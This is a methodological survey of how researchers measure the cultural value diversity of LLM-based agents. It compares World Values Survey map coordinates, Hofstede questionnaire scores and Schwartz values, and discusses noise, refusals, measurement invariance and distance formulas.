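*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) skips the component analysis and takes a plain average of the standardised answers on each axis. It also splits the autonomy index into its four qualities, so the traditional–secular axis has eight parts, half of them about bringing up children. Each of these versions is defensible, but distances in one are not directly comparable with distances in another.

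### Single answers against national averages

A country's point averages the answers of a thousand or more people, whereas an agent usually gives one answer per question. That difference alone can make the agents look more diverse than they are.

As Daryani and colleagues score it, the question about trust makes up a fifth of the self-expression axis. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another trust most others, the countries' averages differ by 0.2, which puts them 0.2 / 0.447 / 5 = 0.09 apart on the axis. Two agents that each give their country's majority answer differ by a full option, which puts them 0.45 apart. The agents are five times as far apart as the countries, although each has correctly reported its country's typical answer.

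Xu and colleagues compared raw answers, and they avoided this mismatch by using each country's most common answer for the human data too. On the map, the human coordinates are averages by construction, so the agents' coordinates should also be averages. To get them, a researcher can ask each agent what share of its country's population would choose each option, or give each country many agents with different backgrounds and average their answers.

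The problem is worst on short scales. Moving from "rather happy" to "very happy" shifts an agent by 0.28 in Daryani and colleagues' units, the same as moving 4.4 points on the ten-point homosexuality scale. Long scales dominated raw Euclidean distance, but after standardisation, one step on a short scale can move an agent most of the distance from the centre of the map to a typical country, which is 0.40 away.

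### What the choice of ten questions does to a distance

*World Value Survey Data*, a note on selecting survey variables for a model, explains that the ten questions were selected from several hundred variables, favouring those that tap the two main dimensions of variation between cultures. This is sensible for a chart of countries, but it means that distances on the chart don't measure how different countries are in general.

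Suppose that differences between countries make up 30 per cent of the variance on each of ten selected questions and 5 per cent on each of 90 others. The typical gap between two countries on the selected ten is then √(2 × 0.30) = 0.77 standard deviations of individual answers per question. Over all 100 questions, the average share is 7.5 per cent and the gap is √(2 × 0.075) = 0.39, so using only the selected ten doubles the apparent distance between the same countries.

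This matters for the diversity ratio only if agents reproduce some country differences better than others. They may, because a language model's training data probably contains more about which countries are religious, or hostile to homosexuality, than about which ones trust their civil service. If agents reproduced 90 per cent of the country differences on the ten questions and 50 per cent on the rest, their ratio would be 0.90 on the ten and 0.69 on the full set, so the map would hide most of the shortfall.

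Some disagreements don't appear on the map at all. Its ten questions don't cover migration, science or confidence in institutions, so agents that differ only on those subjects land on the same point. Opposite answers within an axis can also cancel out, as when one agent is happy but distrustful and another is unhappy but trusting.

### Cultural prompting in five GPT models

Tao and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o the ten questions. The basic prompt described "an average human being", and they reworded that description in ten ways for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could finish. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged the positions. Without a country in the prompt, all five models were on the self-expression side of the map, near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10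 from Jordan.

The researchers then told each model that it was born and lived in a particular country, and measured how far its answers lay from that country's real position:

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries placed more accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
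| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

These figures measure alignment and are a poor guide to diversity. In the two extreme cases, naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's error from 4.10 to 0.36, while naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43. The two real countries must be between 3.9 and 4.3 apart, since GPT-4o's default position is 4.10 from Jordan and 0.20 from Finland. But the two agents could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 7.1 apart, depending on the direction of the errors, so the diversity ratio for this pair could be as low as 0.28 or as high as 1.7. Tao and colleagues' main results do not include the distances between agents, which are needed to calculate the actual ratio.

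The Finnish agent also shows that movement away from the default does not necessarily indicate cultural knowledge. It moved at least 2.2 units away from a position that was already almost right. The agents for Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan also became less accurate. If such errors point in different directions, they increase a group's diversity, and a researcher who looked only at the spread would count them as a success.

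### Twelve models and an unsteady position

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 88 countries that had complete data. The models had no national identity. Every model they could place fell on the self-expression side, including the Chinese ones. The researchers doubt that the training data fully explain this, and suspect that asking ten questions in English produces part of the pattern.

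The raw answers discussed earlier had more noise than signal in 49 of 117 model–question pairs. This also affects the map, because the noise varies by question and the two coordinates combine answers to several questions. For the typical model, noise was 1.38 times the signal on abortion and 1.18 times on the post-materialist index, but zero on the autonomy index. The highest ratio, 5.56, belongs to AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-oriented model, on abortion. It rests on only five answers across random seeds and nine across wordings, because the model often failed to give a usable answer.

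GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of ten questions, which looks bad for a large commercial model, but this may be partly due to counting sampling noise twice. Nguyen and Ahmad ran GPT-4o with ordinary random sampling in every stage, so the variation they attribute to wording already includes some sampling noise, and the ratio adds it again.

These ratios all divide by the spread between models, but a study of cultural diversity needs the spread between agents of different countries on the same backbone. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points when the wording changed, and the models' averages had a standard deviation of 2.16, which gives a ratio of 0.57. If Claude's agents for different countries had a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio would improve to 0.41. If their standard deviation were 0.8, the ratio would be 1.5, and the wording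 of the prompt would affect the answers more than the country would. The available data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the models were not assigned a nationality.

Tone had a large effect too. Nguyen and Ahmad rewrote the prompt in a friendly and a combative version, and one model, Mistral-7B, moved by up to 2.41 map units, a distance they compare to the gaps between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. A shift of 2.4 units would make a measure of alignment unreliable, but a shift that all agents share cancels out of a measure of diversity, so tone distorts diversity only if it moves some agents more than others. That could well happen, since both tones pushed the models on average towards self-expression and secular values, and an agent that already gives the highest answers can't move any further. A diversity study can check this by computing the score separately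 under each tone.

Mixed backbones are a more serious problem. The average distance between the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place is 3.2 map units, calculated over all 45 pairs from their published coordinates. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, are 3.1 apart. All ten models had the same identity, "a human being", so this average is in effect the noise floor for a group that uses a different backbone for each agent.

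The 3.2 may not be in the same units as the distances in Tao and colleagues' study. Nguyen and Ahmad ran their component analysis on country averages, which vary less than individuals do. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes every difference larger, but they kept the same rescaling constants. The mismatch may be modest, because their position for GPT-4o was within half a unit of the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues.

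### Refusals

One missing answer can remove an agent from the map entirely, whereas a comparison of raw answers loses only that question. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place Llama 3.1-8B, which refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, or AceGPT-7B, which gave no usable answer on national pride under any of 30 prompts. Tao and colleagues lost the Libyan agent on GPT-3.5-turbo for the same reason. Losing one agent from a group of five removes four of the ten pairs. If models refuse most often when they represent conservative countries, the group loses the members that would have been farthest from the rest.

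Zhang replaced unclear or incomplete answers with the middle of the scale, which makes agents that refuse the same question look more alike. Nguyen and Ahmad used a midpoint for AceGPT-7B as an illustration, but they do not recommend the method. The midpoint placed the model among East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to avoid refusals from AceGPT-7B. For the typical model, noise on that item was 1.45 times the signal with this wording and 0.95 times with the survey's own. They advise researchers to leave out items with more noise than signal, which would remove four of the ten for a typical model. This helps when placing a single model on the map, but the remaining items would differ between backbones. A group of agents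 on several backbones would need one common list of items, which might be very short.

### How well newer models separate countries

Daryani and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 countries. Each prompt named a population, such as adults living in Argentina, and asked what share would choose each option, rather than asking the model to play a person. The researchers repeated every query ten times and averaged the results. Both sides of the comparison are therefore national averages, which removes the problem of single answers.

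The models did well, with mean distances of 0.15 to 0.24 from a country's latest surveyed position, whereas the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. Naming the country reduced the error by 61 to 71 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the three newest models in Tao and colleagues' study. Using percentages removes the difference in units, but the studies also differ in the countries covered and the way questions were asked, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

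Daryani and colleagues also report how widely each model spreads the countries on each axis, as a share of the real spread. This comes close to a diversity ratio. The average squared distance between pairs is proportional to the sum of the variances on the two axes, so adding the variances and taking the square root gives one figure for the whole map:

| Model | Traditional–secular axis | Survival–self-expression axis | Both axes | Mean error in position |
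|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.177 |

Two of the four models separate the countries about as widely as the survey does. Claude's positions are the second most accurate, but its diversity is the lowest, so alignment is again a poor guide to diversity. Almost all of the shortfall is on the traditional–secular axis, where Claude places countries a third closer together than the survey does. A researcher who measured only self-expression would find Claude nearly as diverse as people.

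Qwen placed countries 0.12 too high on self-expression on average, which counts against its alignment but has no effect on these ratios.

These ratios are much higher than the 0.46 to 0.82 that Xu and colleagues found with raw answers, but the map alone does not explain the gap, because estimating a population's opinions is a different task from answering as one of its members. A model may correctly estimate that a quarter of a country holds some view, and its agent may still give the majority answer every time. The table is best read as showing the differences between countries that these backbones can estimate, and their agents may show smaller ones.

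Surveys in nine of the 40 countries left out some questions in at least one wave, so Daryani and colleagues scored those countries on fewer parts. Turkey has no score for homosexuality or abortion, and Iraq has scores for only 8 of the 13 parts. This works for comparing a model's portrayal of Turkey with the real Turkey, which was the purpose. Distances between countries need more care, because they can compare averages of different sets of questions, as the distance from Turkey to Brazil does.

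### Movement between survey waves

Daryani and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether models know how countries have changed. They used surveys from about 1999 to 2023 and named the year in the prompt. The models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. For the ten countries with a clear and steady trend, the typical movement ranged from 45 per cent of the real change (Claude) to 68 per cent (Qwen). Every model overstated the movement of the four countries that had hardly changed.

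The models had most trouble with reversals. Six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, changed direction sharply during the period, which gives 24 cases across the four models. The models turned sharply at the right time in seven of these cases, and covered at least half the real distance in only four of those seven.

Shuffling each model's steps between periods tests whether they reflect when change happened, because the match with the survey should get worse if they do. It clearly got worse for Gemini. The evidence was weaker for Claude and GPT, and there was none for Qwen, whose steps seem to follow the general trend towards secular and self-expression values but not the timing in particular countries.

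When a prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This lag probably has little effect on diversity, even when the answers are compared with current data. A country that moves 0.15 units per decade moves about 0.1 in seven years, while two countries are typically 0.67 apart. Most countries also moved in the same direction, and shared movement doesn't change the distances between them.

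Time matters much more if the agents belong to different periods. A simulation might include a Thai agent from 2007 and another from 2018 to represent two stages of one society. Going by these results, the two agents would be too similar, and adding the year to the prompt would not fix this, since naming the latest survey year did not reliably bring any of the four models closer to the country's position.

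### Whether the axes mean the same everywhere

All of these distances depend on a point on the map meaning the same thing in Nigeria as in New Zealand. Alemán and Woods tested whether the self-expression index was measurement invariant across countries and concluded that it was not. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, names them among the few who had tried. He and Hermann Dülmer had attempted much the same test earlier, but answer patterns differed so much between countries that their statistical models never reached a solution.

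Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that this is the wrong test. It requires the items to form a single dimension, to correlate in the same way among individuals in every country, and to show the same pattern between countries as between individuals. The two researchers reject the underlying assumptions that a measure's validity depends only on how well its items correlate with each other and that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. They argue that country-level patterns exist in their own right, and that the real evidence for a measure is its relationship to other variables. Trust and petition-signing could then form a valid dimension for countries even if the two were unrelated among the citizens of each.

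Critics take differences in how items correlate across cultures as a sign that people in those cultures understand the items differently. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023; first published online in 2021) also argue that much of this variation arises mathematically, because answer scales have ends.

For example, suppose that half the people in one country accept homosexuality and half accept abortion. If they are the same people, the correlation between the two answers is 1. In a second country, half accept abortion but only 5 per cent accept homosexuality. Even if everyone in that 5 per cent also accepts abortion, the correlation is only √(0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.23. The two countries would fail a test that required equal correlations, even if everyone understood both questions in the same way.

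*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, a 2022 reply by Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, calls several of these arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. The first objection concerns whether the index is a reflective or a formative measure. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, so they should correlate. A formative measure defines the value as a combination of the answers, much as an index of social status might combine income and education, so the answers need not correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply that they give too little theoretical reason for this and ignore the greater difficulty of validating a formative measure. They also dispute the claim about correlations. Methods such as polychoric correlation can estimate the association between the attitudes behind the answers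 rather than between the answers themselves, so the ends of the scale need not limit it.

The objection about validation seems the stronger of the two. If any set of answers may define a value, we cannot tell from the items whether the definition is bad and must rely on outside evidence. Daryani and colleagues provide a small example of what can go wrong. They checked seven countries' apparent reversals against Welzel's later indices of secular and emancipative values, which supposedly measure the same dimensions. Six of the countries also changed direction on those indices, but Vietnam moved in an almost straight line.

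The two positions imply different ways of handling distances between countries. If Meuleman and colleagues are right, the distance between two countries reflects partly a difference in values and partly a difference in how the questions work, and the share of each is unknown until someone tests it. The human reference should then include only countries where the test succeeds, even if that makes it less varied. If Welzel and Inglehart are right, all the countries can stay, and a distance between national averages is meaningful as long as it relates to other differences between societies.

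On the formative view, two sets of answers that produce the same coordinates count as the same position, even if the individual answers differ. A Brazilian agent that is too religious and too opposed to respect for authority could therefore match Brazil's coordinates exactly and get a perfect score, because its two wrong answers cancel out. Anyone who takes this view should still publish the ten answers beside the coordinates.

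Welzel and Inglehart's defence is also hard to extend from people to agents. It relies on links between national averages and other facts about the same societies, and a simulated Brazil has no such facts of its own. The nearest substitute is the agents' behaviour. A researcher could give them tasks unlike any of the ten questions, such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding whether to report a colleague, and check whether agents far apart on the map also act differently. Until someone does this, the distance between two agents on the map shows only how differently they answer ten questions, even if the same distance between countries shows more than that.

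## Hofstede's dimensions: national scores applied to single agents

Hofstede's scores are calculated from the average answers of a group of respondents, so a single respondent has no proper place in this value space. Researchers have nevertheless applied the scores to single agents, either by giving the agents Hofstede's questionnaire or by writing a country's scores into their prompts.

### Six dimensions from matched samples

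In his 1980 book, Hofstede compared employees in seven occupational categories at 40 national subsidiaries of one company, IBM. The samples were matched, meaning they were similar in every measurable respect except nationality. German and Brazilian employees, for example, had the same employer and the same kinds of job, so neither the employer nor the job could explain a difference between their answers.

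The book had four dimensions, and two more came later:

- Power distance: how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism: whether people mainly look after themselves and their immediate families, or belong for life to close groups that protect them in return for loyalty.
- Masculinity: how sharply a society separates the emotional roles of men, who should be tough and ambitious, from those of women, who should be modest and tender.
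- Uncertainty avoidance: how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations.
- Long-term orientation: how much a society encourages thrift and effort as preparation for the future.
- Indulgence: how freely people may satisfy their desires to enjoy life and have fun.

A researcher can easily match agents by keeping the backbone, age, gender and job the same and changing only the country. Gender matters since women on average score lower on masculinity than men, so the scores of a male Japanese agent and a female Brazilian one would differ because of both gender and country.

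Matching agents to the people behind the published scores is much harder. Hofstede describes a study in which Fischer and Al-Issa gave an Arabic version of his questionnaire to 329 students in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the scores differed from those of IBM's Arab employees around 1970. He replied that the two groups were not comparable, and that only similar scores should have surprised them. A researcher who compares an agent's score directly with a published one makes the same mistake.

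### How the questionnaire turns answers into scores

The current questionnaire is the Values Survey Module of 2013. It has 24 scored items with five numbered options each, plus six questions about the respondent's background. Every dimension uses four items, and no item counts towards two dimensions. The formula for power distance is

power distance = 35(m7 − m2) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m7 is the sample's mean answer to item 7, and so on. In items 7 and 2, respondents rate how important it is to be consulted by their boss and to have a boss they can respect, with 1 for the utmost importance. In item 20, they rate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from never to always. In item 23, they rate their agreement that nobody should have two bosses, with 1 for strong agreement. A sample with means of 2.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 2.6 on items 7, 2, 20 and 23 scores 35 × 0.5 + 25 ×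 0.4 + C = 27.5 + C.

The researcher chooses the constant C, which can bring scores into the range from 0 to 100 or tie new data to Hofstede's older data (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*). If all the agents share the same C, it cancels out of the differences between their scores, so it affects their alignment but not their diversity.

The weights are less flexible, but they differ between some papers. For the second part of the masculinity formula, Masoud and colleagues print a weight of 25, while *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) prints 35. The same answers to the two items in that part therefore produce a 40 per cent larger gap in the second study.

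The formula also shows why the scores suit groups better than individuals. One respondent's power distance can be anywhere from C − 240 to C + 240, while the nine countries that Zhong and colleagues compare score between 35 and 80. On individualism, where all four weights are 35, one respondent can only score C plus a multiple of 35. Two respondents therefore cannot differ by 29 points, as Brazil and Germany would with scores of 38 and 67. People can compute personal scores, but according to Geert Hofstede BV, these "do not reveal your culture".

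### Small variations become large distances

An agent that gives its usual answer nine times in ten and the neighbouring option once in ten has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 on an item. That is a fairly steady agent. But if its answers to the four power-distance items vary independently by this much, the score varies by

0.3 × √(35² + 35² + 25² + 25²) = 0.3 × 60.8 = 18 points.

The nine countries' power-distance scores have a standard deviation of only 16.6. Noise on the other five dimensions is slightly larger, between 20 and 23 points.

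The effect on distance is worse, because both agents vary and the errors add up over all the dimensions. The root-mean-square distance between two agents with the same identity would be 71 points across all six dimensions, compared with 72 for the nine countries. Five agents whose nationalities had no effect could therefore reach a diversity ratio of about 0.98.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. With 50 runs per agent, the noise floor drops from 71 to 10 points, but averaging doesn't remove errors caused by the prompt's wording.

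Small human samples have a similar problem. Eringa, Caudron and colleagues surveyed business students from five countries and concluded that, if anything, Hofstede was right to warn against relatively small samples. His own data for the Arab region came from 141 people in seven countries. He left these countries out of the 1980 book and later combined them into one region.

### Early tests with nationality in the prompt

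Masoud and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to answer the questionnaire as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country. They treated five runs as a sample and averaged the answers. Because they lacked the exact constants, they compared only the order of the three regions on each dimension, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. The average tau was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2.

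These figures are weak evidence. Without ties, three regions can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give a tau of at least 0.33, so a model that ranked them at random would often appear to have some cultural knowledge. Ranks also ignore distance, so agents could be one point apart or fifty and still get a perfect tau.

Zhong and colleagues measured distance. They gave six open models 54 identities each, combining nine nationalities, two genders and three ages, and asked every question ten times. For each dimension, they calculated the standard deviation of the nine national scores. They then averaged the six standard deviations and divided by the same average for Hofstede's published scores. The result is a kind of diversity ratio:

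| Backbone | English | English, options reordered | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

All the ratios are below 1, but the scoring of uncertainty avoidance makes them lower than they should be. Two of the four items for this dimension ask how often respondents feel nervous and how healthy they are. The researchers set both answers to the neutral option for every agent, which removed the more heavily weighted part of the formula. The nine countries also vary most on this dimension. Without it, the highest ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.80, but the lowest rises only from 0.15 to 0.17.

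The lowest ratios may be mostly noise. Each national score averages 60 runs, so if individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, noise alone would produce an average standard deviation of about 2.4 points in the scores. The least diverse case, Llama 2 13B in Chinese, had 3.1.

For four of the six models, switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved the whole set of national scores more than reordering the options did. For Llama 2 7B, the shift was larger than the typical distance between countries. Translation could explain part of the shift, since Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page publishes volunteers' translations without quality control. Agents in a diversity test should all answer in one language, or the test will count the effect of language as a difference in values.

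In both model families with several sizes, the largest version separated the nations less than the smallest did in all three conditions. These are 2023 models, and the result does not establish a general rule about size, but a newer benchmark found a similar pattern.

In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had language models play employees over six simulated workdays and report their engagement, creativity, trust in their team and sense of safety at work. In one test, they shifted the employees' personality traits to reflect Hofstede's scores for six nations. Gemma-3-27B barely separated the cultures, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B separated them strongly. The differences between nations went in the published direction in up to 75 per cent of cases, but the paper does not report their size for the two Gemma models.

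The small model, Gemma-3-4B, showed stronger separation but was not more realistic. Of the 34 models with complete results, it had the largest error in how much an employee's state varied from day to day (0.427, compared with 0.065 for the larger model). It may react too strongly to everything in its prompt, including nationality. Neither result directly measures value diversity, because the study represented cultural differences as personality traits and measured their effect on feelings about work.

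### Agents built from national scores

A country's scores can also go directly into an agent's prompt. In *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China, with 200 agents per region. They treated each Hofstede score as a mean, assumed a standard deviation, and drew every agent's scores from that distribution. One sample prompt describes a 34-year-old German engineer who scores 41.68 on power distance and 69.1 on individualism.

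The diversity within each country is therefore an assumption. If the standard deviation is 10 on all six dimensions, two agents from the same country are typically 35 points apart in their assigned scores. At 20, they are typically 69 points apart, almost the typical distance between the nine countries. Measuring the diversity of the assigned scores would only recover the standard deviation that the researchers chose. It is also doubtful that people from the same country vary along these dimensions at all, since a pattern between countries need not exist between individuals.

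In the sample prompts, an agent from Beijing and one from Hong Kong have identical scores on all six dimensions, to two decimal places. The Hong Kong prompt also mentions the Beijing Winter Olympics and a Beijing passport application, so someone may have copied the text. If the simulation itself used the same scores for both regions, any difference between their agents had to come from other parts of the prompt.

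A more important question is whether the assigned scores affect behaviour. In the simulation, people learned that they would receive extra money for taking part in an experiment, either immediately or after a month and more paperwork. Ni and colleagues compared the agents' three strongest emotions with those found in earlier human experiments, scoring the overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all three the same). For Germany, GPT-4o scored 1.00 both with and without the cultural information. For mainland China, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.42 to 0.10 when the researchers added the cultural information. No model had fear among its top three for mainland China, although the human participants did.

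The test doesn't isolate the effect of the Hofstede scores, because each cultural agent also had a life story and answered in its region's official language. It does show that varied inputs are not enough, and that researchers need to measure diversity in what agents say or do.

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to look for ten vectors that, placed before each question instead of a written prompt, would make a model's questionnaire scores match a country's. This reduced the error for 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For the United States on Llama 3.1 8B, the average error per dimension fell from 21.94 to 2.86 points.

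Agents tuned this way would approach the human reference by construction, so their diversity ratio would be weak evidence about their values. Wrong answers can also cancel out, as they can on the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, if an agent's answers to items 7 and 2 both rise by two points, its power distance stays the same. The researchers call the questionnaire a proxy and also tested the models on dimensions from the World Values Survey. On those dimensions, prompts with a few handwritten cultural examples had the lower error in 9 of the 16 combinations.

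### Which human scores to use

Studies that take a human reference from Hofstede's framework usually use the published country scores, which come from several sources. The Culture Factor, the firm that now publishes the scores, says on its *Frequently asked questions* page that IBM collected the first ones between 1967 and 1973. In 2022 the list grew to 102 countries after a new study by the firm and an advertising agency. Two papers can therefore use different scores for the same country and describe both as Hofstede's, so a study should name the edition it uses.

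The 2013 questionnaire may not reproduce the published scores even when people answer it. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested its scales for power distance, individualism and indulgence in 57 countries and found only weak correlations with existing country scores for the same dimensions. If a study gives the questionnaire to agents and compares the results with published scores, agents that answer exactly as people do today could therefore appear misaligned, and the study could also mismeasure their diversity.

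In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) writes that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has fully replicated it. His survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries supported individualism as a robust dimension, but only with improved measures. According to Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* page, Hofstede liked to say that "dimensions do not exist", because they are products of the imagination that help people understand differences. The page adds that the same questions may have come to mean different things over time.

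A better human reference would use recent human answers to the same 24 items, scored with the same weights. If those answers aren't available, the published scores can still illustrate how the choice of dimensions or formula affects distance.

### Four dimensions or six

Zhong and colleagues list the published scores of nine countries. Four of them are enough to show a reversal:

| Country | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
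|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 77 | 48 | 56 | 40 | 51 | 26 |
| Brazil | 69 | 38 | 49 | 76 | 44 | 59 |
| United States | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 | 26 | 68 |
| Germany | 35 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 83 | 40 |

On the four oldest dimensions, India and Brazil differ by 8, 10, 7 and 36 points, so their Euclidean distance is √(64 + 100 + 49 + 1,296) = 38.8. The United States and Germany differ by 5, 24, 4 and 19 points, which gives 31.3. India and Brazil are farther apart almost entirely because of their 36-point difference in uncertainty avoidance.

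Adding long-term orientation and indulgence increases the distance between India and Brazil to 51.4. But the United States and Germany differ by 57 points on long-term orientation and 28 on indulgence, so their distance more than doubles to 70.8. They are now farther apart than India and Brazil, although no country's scores have changed.

The choice of dimensions can also change the diversity ratio. If an American and a German agent match their countries' scores on the four oldest dimensions but are identical to each other on the two newer ones, their ratio is 1 on four dimensions and 31.3 / 70.8 = 0.44 on six. Since the 2013 questionnaire covers all six, there is little reason to leave two out unless the human data lack them.

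### The Kogut–Singh index

Plain Euclidean distance gives more influence to dimensions on which countries vary widely. Across the nine countries, the variance of uncertainty avoidance is 756, while that of masculinity is 234. The Kogut–Singh index, named after the management scholars Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh, corrects for this. It divides each squared difference by the variance of that dimension and averages the results:

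index = (1/n) × sum of (difference² / variance)

Here n is the number of dimensions. With the nine countries' variances, the pair of India and Brazil scores 0.58 on the four oldest dimensions, and the pair of the United States and Germany scores 0.41. On all six dimensions, the scores are 1.18 and 1.82, so the order still reverses.

Critics object that the index omits the square root and so isn't an ordinary distance. If agents reproduce half of every difference between countries, their ratio is 0.5 with Euclidean distance but 0.25 with the index. Taking the square root of each pair's index before averaging fixes this.

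The choice of formula matters for real results too. For the most diverse case in Zhong and colleagues' study, Llama 2 7B in Chinese, the published standard deviations give these ratios:

| Formula | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|
| Average standard deviation, as in the study | 0.67 |
| Euclidean distance, root mean square over pairs | 0.69 |
| Kogut–Singh index, average over pairs | 0.57 |
| Square root of that average | 0.75 |

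The last figure is higher than the Euclidean one because the index gives less weight to uncertainty avoidance, where the two fixed answers had removed most of the differences between agents.

The variances must come from the human data for both groups. The average squared difference over all pairs in a group is exactly twice the group's variance, so dividing the agents' squared differences by the agents' own variances would give an average of 2 on every dimension. The index would average 2 whether the agents differed by one point or by fifty, and the diversity ratio would always be 1.

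### Mahalanobis distance and small groups of countries

The index also counts correlated dimensions as separate evidence. Across the nine countries, power distance and individualism correlate at −0.75. Countries that accept inequality also tend to be collectivist, so counting both differences in full partly counts the same difference twice.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for correlations as well as variances. For two dimensions, let a and b be the differences divided by their standard deviations, and r the correlation. Then

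distance = √((a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²))

With r = 0, this is the ordinary distance between standardised scores. With a strong correlation, differences that follow the usual pattern count for less and differences that break it count for more. The effect on two pairs of countries is large:

| Pair | Power distance | Individualism | Standardised distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
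| United States and China | 40 and 80 | 91 and 20 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| France and Germany | 68 and 35 | 71 and 67 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

France and Germany come out farther apart than the United States and China because France combines high power distance with high individualism, which is unusual in this group. It is debatable whether they should count as the more distant pair. The formula measures how surprising a difference is given the correlations, so a large but unsurprising difference can count for less than a smaller, more surprising one.

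The adjustment also needs many countries. Six dimensions have six variances and 15 correlations, so with nine countries, it must estimate 21 values from nine sets of scores. With six countries or fewer, the calculation is impossible because the differences between them don't cover all six dimensions. With seven, every pair is exactly √12 (about 3.46) apart, whatever the scores, unless the calculation fails. With nine, the average squared distance is always 12 and no squared distance can exceed 16, which leaves little room for real differences. Xu and colleagues' main group of five countries would be too small for an adjustment based on its own correlations.

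A researcher can avoid this by estimating the variances and correlations from the full list of about a hundred countries and using them for the smaller group and its agents. But Mahalanobis distance would still magnify some of the agents' errors. If two dimensions have a correlation of −0.75, a squared difference that goes against the correlation counts seven times as much as an equally large one that follows it. Countries' scores rarely differ in that direction, but random errors in agents' answers fall equally in both. The researcher therefore has to compute the noise floor with the same formula, and if it is close to the measured diversity, the simpler standardised distance is the safer choice.

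## Schwartz's basic values: diversity of priorities between individuals

Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires give each respondent a profile across ten basic values, whereas Hofstede's formulas need a group of respondents. Schwartz's values are therefore a natural space for agents that each represent one person. They work less well for agents that each represent a country, because average priorities differ little between countries.

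### Ten values in a circle

The European Social Survey (2023) describes values as deep-rooted, abstract orientations that guide or justify people's opinions and actions. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) distinguishes ten types of values by the goal behind each and assesses the theory with 97 samples from 44 countries.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
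|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through demonstrating competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
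| Conformity | Avoiding actions that upset or harm others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and nature | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a life full of novelty is usually less secure.

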